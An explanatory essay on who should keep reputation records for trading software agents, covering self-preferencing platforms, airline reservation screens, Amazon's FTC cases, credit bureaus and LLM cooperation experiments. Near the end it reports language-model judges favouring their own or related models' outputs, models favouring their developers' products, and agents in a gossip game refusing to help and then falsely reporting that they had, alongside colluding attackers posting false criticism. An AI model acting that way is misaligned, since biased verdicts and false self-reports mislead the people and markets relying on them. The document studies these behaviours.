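Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes bribery about ten times easier to deter but hardly helps deter a false mark that nobody can check later. An auditor who samples only the latest reports would therefore deter bribery much better than lies about rivals. Audits of a competing keeper should also cover old marks, so somebody has to preserve the evidence behind them.

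A competing keeper can also leave its own cheating off the record. With α = 2, its agents gain 1 each time they cheat an honest partner. Later partners never learn of the cheating, so the record deters every trader except the keeper.

### Clients who cannot leave

The threat of losing clients deters a keeper from lying only if the clients can go elsewhere. Suppose a share s of clients would stay after a lie was exposed, and the keeper would only have to correct the false mark. The required chance of detection is then the earlier figure divided by 1 − s. If 90% of clients would stay, the required chance rises from 1% to 10% for the keeper with 100 clients. For the keeper with five clients it would be 200%, so even certain exposure would not deter lying, and if all clients would stay, the same would be true for any keeper.

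*Online trade platforms* (Anderson and Bedre-Defolie, 2022) cites a 2020 US House of Representatives report stating that 37% of Amazon's sellers had no other way to reach consumers. If the same share of the 100 clients stayed, the required chance of detection would rise only from 1% to 1.6%. Dependence on a keeper is therefore a small problem in this example when it is moderate, but a very large one when it is nearly total. The 37% may understate sellers' dependence, however, since a seller with its own small website could still lose most of its income by leaving Amazon.

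Dependence can also make each lie more profitable. If customers cannot find a rival anywhere else, a false mark may divert 2 per period instead of 0.5. With 100 clients who would all leave, q would then have to be at least 4.3%.

### When favouritism helps customers

Economists have mostly studied a milder kind of favouritism, in which an intermediary promotes its own products without saying anything false about the others. In *A model of biased intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) argue that the effect on customers depends on how the favoured firm makes its money. They call payoffs congruent when the firm earns more per customer by offering a better deal, as a free online service might if improvements led people to use it more. The extra customers then give the favoured firm a reason to invest, and consumers can end up better off than without the bias. Payoffs conflict when the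 firm earns more at the customer's expense, for instance by raising its price. The favoured firm then offers a worse deal than its rival, and the bias harms consumers.

Cheating is a clear case of conflict because the cheat gains at the partner's expense. A keeper that favours its own agents when recording conduct is therefore likely to make them less honest.

One simple remedy, banning marketplaces from selling their own products, can raise prices. In Anderson and Bedre-Defolie's most basic model, many sellers offer the same product and can reach consumers only through one platform. Suppose consumers buy 1 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs the sellers 0.4. The platform earns most by charging them a commission of 0.3 per unit, which makes the price 0.7. If the platform can make the product for 0.2, it earns more by selling its own version at 0.6. A ban would raise the price back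 to 0.7. If the platform's costs were higher than the sellers', it would leave the sales to them, and a ban would change nothing.

*Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a more realistic model. One outside seller has a better product than the rest, and consumers discover it only by visiting the platform. The platform's own product forces this seller to lower its price there. Under a ban on both running a marketplace and selling on it, the platform may stop selling, which lets the seller charge more, or it may close its marketplace, and consumers then never find the better product. A ban can harm consumers even if the platform would otherwise copy the seller's product or hide it. Hagiu and colleagues find that rules against copying and hiding usually work better than a ban.

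Anderson and Bedre-Defolie get the opposite result when consumers have different tastes and the platform's commission determines how many sellers join. A platform with its own products then charges outside sellers more, which pushes customers towards its own goods even if it ranks everything fairly. They call this "insidious steering". A ban helps consumers if the platform carries on as a marketplace, but harms them if it closes the marketplace and sells only its own goods, which it is likely to do when those goods are very good or very cheap to make.

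A record keeper could steer customers in the same way through its query fee. In the law merchant example with α = 2 and δ = 0.9, raising a rival's fee from 0.1 to 0.9 would cut the value of the rival's good standing from 8.1 to 0.9, less than the 1 it could gain by cheating. Partners would then have reason to distrust the rival, even though every entry in the record was true. Requiring the keeper to charge everyone the same fee would not solve this, because its own agents would be paying the fee to their owner.

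Taxes can backfire as well. France introduced a tax on Amazon's marketplace revenue in 2019, and Amazon raised its commissions on the French site by the same amount. Anderson and Bedre-Defolie recommend taxing the platform's sales of its own products instead, since that gives it less reason to promote them.

*Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also finds mixed results from a ban on favouritism alone, which leaves the platform free to sell. In its model, the platform limits the number of outside sellers by giving them low visibility. If it must show everyone fairly, it raises its commission instead. When the platform has few products of its own, the commission rises only slightly and more sellers join, but when it has many, the commission can rise so much that fewer sellers join than before. This is a problem for regulators, who mostly worry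 about the platforms with the largest presence in their own markets.

Other economists are less concerned about the dual role. In *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, Etro (2023) surveys theoretical work and concludes that the conditions for harm are rarely met. In *Hybrid Platform Competition*, Li, Li and Luo (2026) find that competing platforms add their own products mainly to attract buyers and only secondarily to displace sellers.

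In the models that support letting a record keeper also trade, the argument depends on benefits such as lower prices and better products. Falsely marking a trader as a cheater has no comparable benefit, since it removes an honest trader and makes the whole record less informative. The models therefore support letting a keeper trade but not letting it judge its rivals unchecked.

### Airlines that owned the screens

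In the 1980s, most American travel agents found flights through computer reservation systems that belonged to airlines. American Airlines owned Sabre, and United Airlines owned Apollo. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported 44,300 Sabre terminals in the offices of 10,600 travel agents, and 32,660 Apollo terminals in 7,400 more. Both systems listed competing airlines' flights, and an agent in a hurry would often book one of the first flights on the screen.

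Before 1984 the displays could be strongly biased, according to *Airline Computerized Reservation Systems*, a 1986 report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. American's president, Robert Crandall, defended the practice to Congress in 1983, calling the preferential display of American's flights "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system". Sabre also reportedly withheld Continental's discount fares on 49 routes where Continental competed with American. Withholding fares was closer to a false report than to a biased ranking, because a travel agent could scroll past American's flights but could not find a fare the system had left out.

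The Los Angeles Times quoted an estimate that Sabre moved $120 million a year in revenue from competing airlines to American. That is $2,400 a year for each of about 50,000 terminals, the kind of lasting gain that m stands for in the example. The owners denied abusing their position. United and American told the GAO that their returns on the systems were in line with those in other industries and rewarded them for innovation.

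In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, required the systems to display all participating airlines' flights fairly. United challenged the rules, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld them in 1985. The rules let the airlines keep their systems and regulated only how they ran them.

The rules did not remove every advantage. Sabre and Apollo together still had 71% of the market in 1988. A later GAO report described remaining differences in how the systems connected to their owners' internal computers, which could make booking the owner's flights easier and more reliable. These differences were harder to observe than a biased screen. The companies believed the differences had little effect on bookings but promised to eliminate them. A rule against visible favouritism may therefore encourage keepers to favour themselves in less visible ways.

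The rules governed the conduct of the systems' owners for twenty years. By the time the government reconsidered the rules, airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, so the owners no longer competed with the airlines shown on the screen. The Department of Justice supported deregulation on the assumption that this change of ownership was permanent, and advised close scrutiny of any airline that tried to buy back in. The government's final decision, in the Federal Register (2004), ended the rules but kept the power to act against anti-competitive conduct.

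### Amazon's rankings and penalties

Evidence that Amazon favours its own products comes from journalists, researchers and regulators. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) recorded what volunteers saw when they searched the site, and found that Amazon's own brands ranked higher than similar products from others. The Markup's *Amazon Ranks Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (2023) recounts an earlier investigation by the same outlet that reached the same conclusion. The FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it placed its own products above ones it knew were better. Evidence of what Amazon knew would matter because a high ranking could otherwise reflect some merit that outsiders cannot measure.

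Another part of the FTC's case has more to do with records of conduct. Most purchases on Amazon go through the Buy Box, the part of a product page that presents one seller's offer as the default. According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), the FTC says Amazon has disqualified sellers' offers from the Buy Box since 2015 if it finds a lower price elsewhere. Until 2019, Amazon's contracts also expressly forbade sellers to offer discounts outside Amazon. The FTC and the states suing with it say these pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules are about customer trust.

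If the FTC is right, the harm came from Amazon treating a seller's lower price elsewhere as misconduct, which it could do even with an accurate record of prices. A record keeper that competes with its clients can therefore abuse its position by choosing what counts as cheating, and an audit that only checks whether reports are true would miss this.

No court has yet decided these claims. Each side answered the other's final pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, and replies are due on 23 December. Judge John H. Chun plans to start a trial without a jury in Seattle on 29 March 2027. That date could still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides argued over whether delays in a related California case should push it back.

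The FTC and 22 states brought a second case on 31 August 2026. They allege that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion by manipulating how it priced ads, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Amazon (2026) replied that the average price of a click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, while ads became better at producing sales. Advertisers see their own bills and results but not how the auction works, much as a trader sees its own mark but not how the keeper treats others.

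### European rules on ranking and data

The European Union acted against Google before passing general rules. De Cornière and Taylor mention the €2.42 billion fine that the European Commission imposed in 2017, after finding that Google had favoured its own comparison shopping service. They add that American and English authorities had declined to penalize related practices.

The EU's Digital Markets Act now forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to rank their own products more favourably than those of others. It also restricts how they use the data that business customers generate. Colangelo (2024), in *A Competition Law & Economics Analysis of Sherlocking*, points out that such restrictions can go beyond copying products and cover any business decision that relies on the data. ("Sherlocking" is a nickname for a platform's imitation of products made by firms that depend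 on it.)

The restriction on data matters for record keepers because a trader who asks about a partner reveals that the two are about to make a deal. A keeper that competes with the partner could quickly make the trader a better offer, without changing the record. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover queries as well as reports.

Rules about data can have unintended consequences. Decarolis and Li (2026) report some in *Gatekeepers and Self Preferencing*, a study of the display advertising market after France's competition authority had Google commit to sharing data by June 2022. One reason they give is that sellers usually choose the services needed to complete a sale, but the choice also affects buyers.

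### Shopping agents from outside

Software agents could make customers less dependent on any one marketplace, because an agent can compare several sites and consult records the marketplace does not control. This depends partly on whether the marketplace is allowed to block agents.

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon tried to block the assistant, and in March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to stop, but a federal appeals court threw out the order on 4 August. Rijo (2026) explains the reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. US computer crime law applies to a person who accesses a computer without permission. Comet runs on the user's machine and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court therefore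 held that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The decision does not give all agents a right of access. It sent the case back to the lower court, and Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service. The reasoning depends on the agent running in the user's own browser, so an agent that contacts the marketplace from its maker's servers might get a less favorable ruling. An outside agent can have conflicts of interest too, such as when its maker earns commissions from certain shops.

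### Models that favour their own work

A language model that judges disputes or rates agents can favour its maker without anyone intending it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), models scored summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people. They gave their own summaries higher scores than others that human judges considered equally good. Training that made a model better at recognising its own writing also strengthened this preference.

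This bias can extend to related models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared nine models' judgments with those of human experts to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. It found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of other models from the same family. *DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) tested models from five companies for manipulative behaviour and found that some favoured their developers' products.

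These experiments tested opinions about text and products. Verdicts about who cheated whom may be less biased because they rest more on facts. But the results suggest that removing names from the evidence would not make a judge neutral, since a model may recognise the style of a related agent's messages. Fear of losing clients also does little to prevent a bias the operator hasn't noticed. An auditor could test for this bias by giving the model the same dispute twice, with the two sides' writing styles swapped the second time. A market could also require judges from different makers to agree before it marks an agent as a cheat.

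### Rival lenders that share their records

Credit bureaus show that competitors can keep a useful record together. A lender that reports on its borrowers helps its rivals avoid the bad ones and lure away the good ones. Even so, many lenders share these records voluntarily.

Pagano and Jappelli (1993), in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, model lenders that each know their local borrowers but nothing about people who have just moved to the area. Sharing records lets lenders assess these newcomers. Sharing is more attractive when borrowers move often and differ widely in risk, and less so when it would expose lenders to more competition.

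Suppose that information about a newcomer saves a lender 2 on average, and that sharing an existing borrower's record costs it 0.5, because rivals can then offer that borrower a lower rate. If a share x of borrowers are newcomers, sharing pays when 2x > 0.5(1 − x), or when x exceeds 20%. In a town where people seldom move, the share of newcomers would probably be lower than that, and lenders would keep their records to themselves.

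Padilla and Pagano (1997), in *Endogenous Communication among Lenders and Entrepreneurial Incentives*, found another advantage of sharing records. A lender that alone knows a borrower is reliable can later charge that borrower a high rate. Borrowers expect this and put less effort into making their businesses succeed, since the lender would take much of the benefit. Sharing records commits lenders to competing for good borrowers. Borrowers then work harder and default less, which can be worth more to the lenders than the high rates they give up.

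The same argument could apply to a company that runs a record for software agents. If only the company can see which agents are reliable, good agents have little reason to build a reputation with it. Opening the record could attract better agents and more trade, but the company would lose some of its power over them.

Shared records can contain lies about the people they describe. A lender loses nothing by giving a good borrower a bad rating, and the rating makes rivals less likely to make that borrower an offer. Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess (2017), in *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation*, found that when a public credit registry was about to reveal banks' ratings to competitors, the banks downgraded good borrowers about whom they had favourable private information. They also upgraded some weak borrowers who owed money to several banks, so that the other banks would not rush to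 collect.

Credit bureaus limit such lies mainly by recording checkable facts, such as a missed payment. The banks in this case reported their own ratings, which are much easier to distort. Competitors who share a record should therefore report what happened and leave the rating to whoever reads the record.

### Ownership, portability and audit

In the earlier example, the keeper has 100 clients, and only 10% of them would leave after an exposure. The chance of detection, q, must therefore be at least 10% for the keeper to stay honest. The table compares remedies by showing the q required under different arrangements.

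| Arrangement | Chance of detection needed per period |
|---|---|
| A competitor owns the keeper | 10% |
| All the traders own it jointly, and each can block a false mark | none |
| Some traders own it jointly, and the victim is an outsider | 10% |
| A neutral company owns it, and nobody can bribe it | none |
| A neutral company owns it, and bribes are easy to arrange | 10% |
| Portable records let half the clients leave | 2% |
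| An outside authority imposes a fine of 20 for each exposed lie | 2% |

Joint ownership protects the owners from one another, because each has a reason to resist bias that would send its business to the others. It doesn't protect outsiders, whose business the owners can divide among themselves. Airline reservation systems show both the arrangement and its weakness. A 1988 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes European airlines building a joint reservation system and British Airways preparing to buy 11% of Apollo. Apollo later became part of Galileo, which several airlines owned. According to the Federal Register (1997), the US government was still considering complaints that Galileo had changed its display in a way that benefited its principal owners, including United. Joint owners may also use their meetings to fix prices. A jointly owned keeper should therefore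 be open to new members on equal terms, and no majority should be able to enter a mark against a minority owner without evidence.

Separation removes the keeper's own reason to lie, but the business it used to belong to would still profit from a false mark and could pay for one. If such payments were easy to arrange, the two companies together would gain exactly as much from false marks as before. Separation helps because a bribe between companies is riskier and leaves more evidence than a decision inside one company. After the split, the keeper still needs the fees and audits that keep any neutral keeper honest. Separation can also reduce innovation. Anderson and Bedre-Defolie describe a model by Erik Madsen and Nikhil Vellodi in which splitting a platform from its own brand always does so, and by more than a ban on copying would.

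An agent with a portable record can move to another keeper without starting again as a newcomer, so a keeper that mistreats its clients loses more of them. The agent's past partners need to sign the record, because otherwise the new keeper would have to trust the old keeper's account, including any false marks. The new keeper also needs a way to check that the agent has not left out bad reviews. Portability does little good if customers still consult only the old keeper.

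An outside audit can deter a competitor that owns the keeper from lying, even when no clients can leave, if an authority can impose a fine. With all 100 clients captive, a fine of 20 would be enough if the chance of detection were at least 2.5%. The fine has to be large compared with the diverted business, and larger still if the authority takes years to investigate, because the keeper profits in the meantime. Auditors would need to see the rules for fees, rankings and penalties as well as the reports, because a competing keeper can do much of the damage without recording anything false.

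Separating record keeping from trading is the better choice when others could supply most of what the keeper sells, as when airlines ran reservation screens. When the keeper also makes some of the best products, models of marketplaces suggest letting it keep selling and regulating how it keeps the record. Small groups of similar traders can own a keeper jointly, as long as newcomers can join. Portable records are useful in all these cases, but only if there is a second keeper that customers are willing to consult.

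## Testing whether agents cooperate when records exist

A proof that honest trade is an equilibrium doesn't show that agents will reach it. The law merchant game, for instance, also has an equilibrium in which nobody checks the record. Only experiments can show which outcome a real population reaches.

### What buyers pay for a good record

Comparing sellers on a real market reveals little about what a record is worth, because sellers with good ratings may also have better goods or write better descriptions. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by using a single seller. An established eBay dealer with a high reputation sold matched pairs of vintage postcard lots, one lot in each pair under the dealer's usual name and the other under a new name. Buyers were willing to pay more for lots sold under the established name, by 8.1% of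 the selling price.

The experiment measures how buyers respond to a record. It cannot show whether the record keeps sellers honest, because the same dealer sold under both names, but the premium gives a rough idea of the incentive. If a seller who takes the money and ships nothing saves goods worth half the price, but loses the whole premium on every later sale, then cheating is profitable only when the discount factor from one sale to the next is below about 0.86. The lost premium is worth 0.73 of the price of one sale at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 0.32 at 0.8. A premium of this size might therefore restrain a busy dealer but not somebody who sells a few things a year.

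A second experiment compared fairly new sellers with and without negative feedback. One or two negative ratings had no effect on prices, even though these sellers had few positive ratings to set against them. In a 2003 version of the paper, Resnick and colleagues called this surprising. The dealer's premium therefore seems to have come from a long good record. An established seller who cheated and then changed names would lose that premium, much as newcomers pay dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. A new seller who cheated had little to lose by either keeping the name or changing it.

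Laboratory experiments can also vary the record while keeping the payoffs fixed. Bolton and colleagues did this in their student auctions, but all their traders had some kind of record, so the experiment compared better records with worse ones.

### Six models, four games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, ran a broader comparison with language models. They used four games in which each agent is tempted to act against the common interest. One is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the running example (α = 2, β = 1), except that every payoff is higher by 1. The others are:

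- Traveler's dilemma: two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both do well at 5, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other.
- Trust game: an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business while the partner decides whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives each of them 10, and refusing to do either gives each 4. A partner who keeps the returns from a full investment gets 20, and the investor gets nothing.
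- Public goods game: three agents decide whether to pay into a common pool, as in Wei and colleagues' game, but here the pool grows only by half.

The models played each game without any help and under five arrangements. In one, they faced the same partners repeatedly. In two others, they met new partners at random each round and saw a record. The simple record showed the outcomes of a partner's last three rounds, and the richer record added the earlier rounds of the agents that partner had met. The fourth arrangement was a mediator that could move for the agents, and the fifth was a contract that attached payments to each move and took effect if everybody signed. Agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

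Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points and gave the moves neutral labels such as A0 and A1. In the repeated games, they told the models that another round would follow with probability 0.8. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

The table converts the average payoffs to a scale on which 0 means that everybody cheats and 1 that everybody cooperates.

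| Game | No mechanism | Simple record | Richer record | Fixed partners | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

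Records did worst on average, but their results varied widely between games. In the trust game, the simple record recovered two thirds of the possible gains, whereas in the traveler's dilemma it achieved nothing. One likely reason is that only one side of the trust game is tempted to cheat an honest partner. An investor who expects the partner to share does best by investing, so the record has to restrain only the partner, much as eBay's ratings mainly have to restrain sellers.

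### Why the scores are surprising

Tewolde and colleagues had proved that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the game, agents can reach that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium with a mediator, with a contract, or, if another round is likely enough, with fixed partners or a rich record. They use simple strategies, cooperating until somebody breaks the rules and then returning to the worse equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues expected some differences between mechanisms but were surprised by how large they were.

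The incentives in the prisoner's dilemma were strong enough to deter cheating. An agent gains 1 by cheating but loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95, if honest partners avoid it for the three rounds its offence stays visible. But the theorem does not rule out the equilibrium in which everybody cheats. With only three rounds visible, the proof also gives a weaker result for records and fixed partners, because the threats that support the equilibrium may not be credible.

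Mediators and contracts require less trust in other agents than records do. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the contracts that models proposed made cooperation at least as good as cheating, whatever the partner did. Delegating to a well-designed mediator is equally safe. One agent with a good proposal can therefore solve the problem for everybody, and in most of the games at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time. With a record, cheating is still the most profitable move in the current deal, so an agent has a reason to cooperate only if it believes that later partners will read, understand and act on the record.

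The higher scores for mediators and contracts also reflect powers that a record keeper lacks. A mediator makes moves for the agents, and someone has to enforce a contract's payments.

### What the models did with the record

The models reliably punished bad conduct, cheating 80% to 100% of the time when a partner had cheated in the previous round. But they did not reward good conduct, and cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

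That comparison is flawed because agents without a history appear mainly in the first round, before anyone has been cheated. If the same pattern holds in later rounds, it weakens the incentive to be honest. Let G be the difference between how often partners are honest with an agent that has a good record and with one that has a bad record. In this prisoner's dilemma, meeting an honest partner instead of a cheat adds 2 to an agent's payoff, and cheating adds 1. If a bad mark affects only the next deal, honesty is worthwhile when 0.8 × 2G is at least 1, or G is at least 0.63. If the mark counts equally in all three rounds for which it is visible, G must be at least 0.26. So if known cheats meet honest partners 10% of the time, agents with good records must meet them at least 36% of the time if the mark counts in all three rounds, or 73% if it affects only the next deal.

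Early cheating made matters worse. In the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, every model except the two versions of Gemini undercut or withheld its contribution at least half the time, so many agents had a bad record before anyone could read it.

Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 types of justification. Across the mechanisms, the models mostly referred to their own payoffs and to equilibrium play, so failing to see the games as strategic does not explain the low scores. With records, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about what other agents intended or would do, a higher share than under any other mechanism. Reciprocity, or treating others according to how they have behaved, appeared occasionally with fixed partners but not with records. The written reasoning fits the models' behaviour here, though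 it may not reveal what caused their decisions.

Results from a fifth game, the stag hunt, suggest that the models could read the records. In this game, cooperation is the best move for an agent that expects its partner to cooperate, so the agents only have to coordinate. The average payoff, out of 5, was 3.67 without a mechanism and 4.96 with the simple record, which did better than fixed partners, a mediator or a contract. The record helped agents predict what their partners would do, but the same kind of record did much less to deter cheating when cheating was profitable.

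### More history and a longer future

Scores were lower with the richer record than with the simple one in all four dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the extra layers, or the way the prompt described them, did more harm than good. They note a possible parallel in a laboratory study by Milinski and colleagues (2001), which found that simple first-order rules explained people's decisions better than rules that also consider whom someone had dealt with.

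This finding is less certain in the prisoner's dilemma. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the number of rounds shown and the chance of another round, the richer record did better in two of the five settings. With two rounds shown, the richer record scored 0.54 and the simple record scored 0.49. A record keeper should be cautious about adding detail, but the evidence does not show that it always hurts.

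With the simple record, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell as the chance of another round rose, from 0.54 at 70% to 0.41 at 80% and 0.32 at 90%. A longer future should make a good record more valuable, so the models' choices evidently did not reflect that value in the way the theory assumes.

People may use records differently than agents do. Tewolde and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001), in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. But in that experiment, people who had received help then helped somebody else, which requires no record of the recipient's conduct.

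### Would better strategies take over?

A mixed population of models may do badly at first and improve as users switch to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and letting the more successful ones spread over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With fixed partners, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators and contracts it rose to about 1.

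They could not run the same simulation for records. It uses each model's payoff against each possible set of opponents, weighted by the models' shares of the population. With records, what two agents earn together depends on how other agents treated them earlier and on what those agents had seen, so a payoff measured in one population may not apply in another.

A direct test would run whole populations with different mixtures of models. Six models, with shares varied in steps of 20%, would give 252 mixtures. Running each mixture three times in each of four games would take 3,024 runs. Until someone runs this test, the comparison between 0.32 for records and 0.99 for fixed partners after selection is biased against records.

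How much a model earned in other settings did not predict how much it earned with records. The Gemini model without reasoning earned the most with fixed partners and with contracts, but the least under both kinds of record, where the small Qwen model earned the most.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced a great deal since then, so a designer should test current models before relying on the benchmark's scores for records. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde presents the benchmark as the start of a longer research programme. An early follow-up tests whether signals of similarity between models, rather than records of conduct, can induce cooperation.

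### Gossip on a public log

A second experiment from 2026 had much more favourable results. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* used a donor's game in which helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. Nine agents met in random pairs, and no pair met twice. The instructions described each agent as rational and interested only in its own payoff, with a discount factor of 0.99.

After each deal, the recipient wrote a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. All messages stayed in one permanent log that every agent could read. This closely resembles a central record keeper that stores complaints without judging them, though the paper calls it decentralized because nobody checks the messages or assigns reputations.

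The table shows how often donors helped in populations that each ran on a single model. In two variants, recipients could send only a 1 or a 0. In the last variant, donors could also publish reports about themselves.

| Model | No messages | Written messages | 1 or 0, meaning not explained | 1 or 0, meaning explained | Donors also report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
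| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% | 71% |

Written messages increased help in every population. o4-mini helped 20% of the time when nobody had explained the signals, and 99% when all agents knew that 1 meant approval. One o4-mini donor that refused to help reasoned that unexplained signals could not enforce anything. Adding a sentence that explains what a mark means may therefore be one of the easiest improvements a record keeper can make.

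Letting donors describe their own conduct caused cooperation to collapse in several populations. Some agents refused to help and then claimed they had, contradicting the recipient's message. Qwen3-235B donors never helped and reported their conduct truthfully only 36% of the time. DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini were hardly affected. A record keeper whose clients may include weaker models should probably keep the donor's account separate from the recipient's, or leave out the donor's account.

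When the agents faced a deliberate, persistent cheat, they helped it less often as its record grew. In another test, two attackers never helped anyone, praised each other, and falsely criticized everybody else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they compared the messages they received with their own experience.

### When the incentive disappears

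The same experiment also tested whether the incentive was why agents helped. In one check, agents knew that the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, in which case theory predicts that nobody will help. DeepSeek's reasoning model went from helping 100% of the time to never helping, and o4-mini's rate fell to 2%, even though both could still read the messages. GPT-4o mini still helped 96% of the time, so the record cannot explain much of its behaviour.

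Honest donation is an equilibrium when the discount factor δ is at least 0.2, the cost of help divided by its benefit. DeepSeek's reasoning model helped 0% of the time at δ = 0.1, 80% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.99. A reputational incentive should produce this pattern, which is the opposite of the one in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma.

The prompts helped the agents by explaining how to test whether a strategy was an equilibrium. Without that explanation, Kimi K2's cooperation rate in a related prisoner's dilemma fell from 70% to 14%. The strongest models did not need it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, cooperated every time with or without the explanation.

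In a test closer to commerce, six sellers chose the quality of their goods, and six buyers chose between cheap standard products and expensive customized ones. Public reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% with DeepSeek's reasoning model and from 0% to 80% with Llama 4 Maverick. With o4-mini, that share barely changed, from 82% to 83%, but customized purchases rose from 27% to 72% because reviews made buyers more willing to trust sellers that were already mostly honest.

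### Why the two experiments disagree

The size of the reward is one difference. In the gossip game, help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, and the discount factor of 0.99 was far above the required 0.2. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, cooperation gave the partner only twice what the cooperator gave up, and the chance of another round was 0.8, compared with a required discount factor of 0.5 under full information. CoopEval's average also includes games with less familiar incentives, such as the traveler's dilemma.

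Another difference is that each gossip population ran on one model, so its members were likely to interpret messages in similar ways, while agents in CoopEval's mixed groups had to guess how unfamiliar models would respond.

The two records also differed in content. CoopEval listed moves and points under neutral labels, while the gossip log contained opinions and warnings in ordinary language. The gossip prompts told donors that the message about them would be permanent and might affect how others treated them, and told recipients to judge whether a donor was trustworthy. These instructions made the purpose of the record much more obvious, though they did not order anyone to cooperate.

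Neither experiment varied all these features one at a time, so nobody yet knows how much each contributed. The results with 1s and 0s suggest that the meaning of the record matters a lot. It would be useful to repeat CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma with one added sentence explaining how agents should treat good and bad records.

The gossip results also rest on short histories. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so each agent acted as donor only four times. Some averages combine very different runs. Qwen3-235B's 69% came from five runs with a standard error of 24 points, about what we would expect if most populations settled near full cooperation and the rest near none. That would fit a theory with two equilibria, but it also means that an average of only a few runs can easily be misleading.

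Two earlier experiments, both described in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, leave open whether cooperation can develop without favourable starting conditions. In RepuNet (Ren and colleagues, 2025), agents update explicit reputation scores from their own encounters and from gossip, and use the scores to decide whom to stay connected to. However, the population starts with some altruistic agents. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found that cooperation could develop over successive generations of agents, but this depended on favourable starting conditions.

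### A test plan for a record keeper

A designer testing whether a particular record works should start with the models, payoffs and instructions that the market will use. The plan below uses the prisoner's dilemma with α = 2 and β = 1, a 0.8 chance of another round, and a record of each agent's last three deals. Agents meet at random and know a partner only through the record. Some populations should include a few agents that always cheat, because a record that works only among well-behaved agents is of little use.

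| Condition | What agents see | What to measure | Expected result if the record does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | Only their own past deals | How often agents are honest | Little honesty |
| True record | The partner's actual conduct | Honesty, payoffs, and G | Much more honesty, and G above 0.26 |
| Noisy record | The same, with 5%, 10% or 20% of entries reversed | How fast honesty falls, and how long innocent agents stay excluded | A gradual decline |
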